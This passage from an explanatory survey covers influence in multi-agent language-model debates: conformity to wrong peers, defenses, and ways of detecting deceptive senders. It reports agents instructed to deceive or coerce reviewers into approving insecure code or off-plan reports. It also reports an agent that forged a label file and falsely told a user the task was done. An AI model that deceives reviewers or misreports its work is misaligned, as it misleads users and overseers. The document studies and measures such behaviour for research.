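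Speaking order also affected the results. Receivers adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last in each turn, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. A fair comparison between senders therefore has to match their places in the speaking order as well as their opportunities.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Rates like these can also describe receivers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer 2,500 questions alone, then again after reading answers, without reasons, from six scripted peers. The peers all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or, in the mixed condition, split so that three gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

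The table shows the percentage of correct answers lost and wrong answers corrected, first with mixed peers and then with unanimous ones.

| Model | Correct answers lost: mixed / all wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed / all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 / 95.5 | 55.6 / 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 / 61.3 | 24.4 / 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 / 18.4 | 3.2 / 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 / 79.6 | 44.0 / 59.0 |
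| All four | 15.6 / 62.9 | 32.7 / 51.5 |

Overall, peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer raised the rate of harmful changes by 47.3 points, while peers who unanimously gave the correct answer raised the rate of corrections by 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that agreement among peers misleads models much more easily than it corrects them.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the mixed condition already favors the correct answer. Switching from mixed to all-correct peers increases the votes for the correct answer from three to six, while switching to all-wrong peers increases the votes for one wrong answer from at most one to six and removes all three votes for the correct answer. We would expect the larger change to have a larger effect even on a receiver that treated right and wrong answers alike. With unanimous peers, the two rates are much closer, at 62.9% and 51.5%.

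The remaining gap may reflect the difficulty of the questions. Qu and colleagues point out that questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that a bare answer gives it little help in solving them. The pattern also isn't universal, since Mistral's corrections rose more than its errors. When Hao and colleagues compared GPT-4o agents with equal support from peers, the agents accepted corrections more readily than errors.

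Becker and colleagues found a similar advantage for true information on WinoGrande, a common-sense test. Giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, whereas giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. Whether errors spread more easily than corrections seems to depend on the model, the question and the evidence agents can offer.

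Titles had a smaller effect than unanimity. Giving one of the mixed peers a title such as "team leader" raised the share of correct answers lost from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the share of wrong answers corrected from 32.7% to 30.4%. As more peers had titles, models switched more often to the answer those peers endorsed, whether it was right or wrong.

### Resisting errors without refusing corrections

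An agent that never changes its answer can't be misled, but it can't be corrected either, so a defense should lower the rate of harmful changes without lowering the rate of beneficial ones. Simple prompts often fail this test. Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong, and that asking models to reflect before a final decision made them less willing to change their answers. The warning that Hao and colleagues gave to agents likely to conform reduced both good and bad adoptions.

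Becker and colleagues had better results with one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had the false passage, the warning clearly raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of models and tasks, by up to 18 points with a vote. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, none of these changes being statistically significant. The warning was about a passage rather than peers, so the experiment doesn't show that agents with such a warning would still accept a peer's correction. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote never raised accuracy.

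Another approach is to train models to resist harmful persuasion while accepting beneficial corrections. This is how Becker and colleagues summarize *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, an early study by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal. Training only on misleading peers would reward a model for ignoring everyone, and training only on helpful peers would reward it for agreeing with everyone. Even a model that handled both kinds of peer well would have learned which answers to accept, which is not quite the same as recognizing manipulation.

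### Honest errors and dishonest corrections

The misinformed agents in Becker and colleagues' experiment produced C→W arrows by reporting what they had read, without manipulating anyone. Manipulation can also produce a W→C arrow. Suppose that in the first bridge debate Agent 2 had invented the line from the archive, and B happened to be correct. Agent 1's flip would still be W→C, so a graph colored by correctness would show a correction by Agent 2. But Agent 1 would now have a false belief about the archive, and the same trick could have moved Agent 1 to a wrong date.

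Smith and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deliberate influence according to how it changes the receiver's decision.

- In persuasion, the sender supplies information, arguments or framings, and the receiver comes to prefer what the sender wants.
- In deception, the sender changes the receiver's factual premises by supplying false information.
- In coercion, the sender changes the receiver's incentives by threatening and imposing costs.

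None of these definitions depends on whether the result is correct. Deception and coercion are forms of manipulation. Persuasion can be either correction or manipulation, because Smith and colleagues define it to include both social pressure and rational argument.

In three of the tests, an agent asked a reviewer to approve something the reviewer had grounds to reject: a proposal that conflicted with a data-protection policy, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered plan. Instructing the agent to persuade raised the approval rate by 18.9 points, instructing it to deceive raised it by 31.2, and instructing it to coerce raised it by 5.7. Part of each increase may come from extra chances to approve, because these runs continued after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

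Persuasion led to bad approvals even though the agents had instructions not to lie or make threats. Coercion would have been hard to detect from the reviewers' explanations, because no reviewer cited a threat as its reason for approving.

### Checking the sender's honesty and the receiver's reasons

To classify an arrow, researchers need evidence about what the sender knew and what its message contained. The table shows how four versions of the bridge debate would differ, assuming that the sender reports its private answer truthfully.

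| What Agent 2 does | New answer correct? | Private answer matches public one? | Claim matches what Agent 2 read? | Claim is true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a genuine record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quotes a false record in good faith | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Invents a record for an answer it believes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Invents a record for an answer it rejects | No | No | No | No |

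Comparing private and public answers reveals only the last case. Researchers must also ask about an agent's individual claims to detect whether it invented evidence for a true answer.

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) collected this kind of information in Werewolf, a game in which two of eight players secretly work against the others. After each public statement, the speaker privately records whether the statement was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted a fact, diverted attention or made something up. The other players record how suspicious they find it. The speaker also explains its choice, which can help separate a lie from uncertainty. Smith and colleagues use a simpler version, asking the influencing agent after each run whether it said anything it believed to be false.

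An agent may also give false answers in private, so these reports are only part of the evidence. An agent that admits to leaving something out isn't always manipulating the others. In Werewolf, a player on the honest side who has learned someone's role may have a good reason to keep it secret for a while.

Documents and tool logs let readers check a message without relying on the sender's word. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' reports to users with a time-ordered record of what the agents saw and did. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. One model told the user about the problem. Another created its own text file with the original filename, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The misleading run scored higher on task completion, so checking the result alone would have rewarded it.

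A language model compares the report with the record and looks for three kinds of deception: false claims, evasive wording about a known problem, and omission of an important fact the agent already knew. An honestly reported failure doesn't count as deception. A tool's output can't show what an agent knew before receiving it. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests worked alone, but the same comparison could apply to debates in which agents search documents or run code. A debate consisting only of reasoning would give researchers fewer facts to check.

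These checks concern the sender. To find out whether the receiver responded to good reasons, researchers can replace a sound argument with an unsound one that has the same conclusion, length and tone, and then calculate

sensitivity to soundness = P(adopts the answer after the sound argument) − P(adopts it after the unsound one)

In the gem problem, an unsound version of the working could count 300 emeralds instead of 280 but still give the correct total of 595. If the receiver adopted 595 in 80% of runs after the sound version and 75% after the unsound one, its sensitivity would be 0.05. The quality of the working would have had little effect on whether the receiver changed its answer, even if the sender had been honest and correct. The test works best on questions that the receiver can't solve alone, because a receiver that notices the mistake and redoes the sum will also reach 595.

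Becker and colleagues came close to this test when they gave single agents either a true passage or a false one about the same question. Agents were 20 to 44 percentage points more accurate with the true passage. But the two passages supported different answers, so an agent that believed whatever it read would also have shown a large difference in accuracy. Holding the conclusion fixed would distinguish agents that respond to reasons from agents that trust whatever they read.

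### Questions with no reference answer

On moral and political questions, researchers have no answer key for coloring the graph's arrows. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging influence by comparison with deliberative polls. In these polls, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about a policy may still accept this as a fair way to change minds, so the shifts in opinion it produces can serve as a standard.

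The researchers had 4,088 people in the United States each talk to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations covered topics from four earlier polls, with 65 policy proposals in all, while a control group talked to a model about travel. After the policy conversations, average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls. The researchers found no such association in the control group, so the topic seems to have mattered.

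Other changes differed between the polls and the conversations with the models. Opinions became less spread out in the polls but slightly more spread out after the conversations, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed only in the polls. A model can therefore meet the standard for the direction of average changes without reproducing all the effects of deliberation. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that similar changes in opinion don't imply that the same process caused them.

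The polls and the experiment both measured changes in human opinion, and we can't assume that three copies of a language model should shift as a representative group of citizens does. The models' training data may also have included reports of the poll results. The standard uses average changes across many proposals, so it can't classify a single arrow in one debate. Researchers can still check a sender's factual claims for errors such as invented statistics, without knowing which policy is better.
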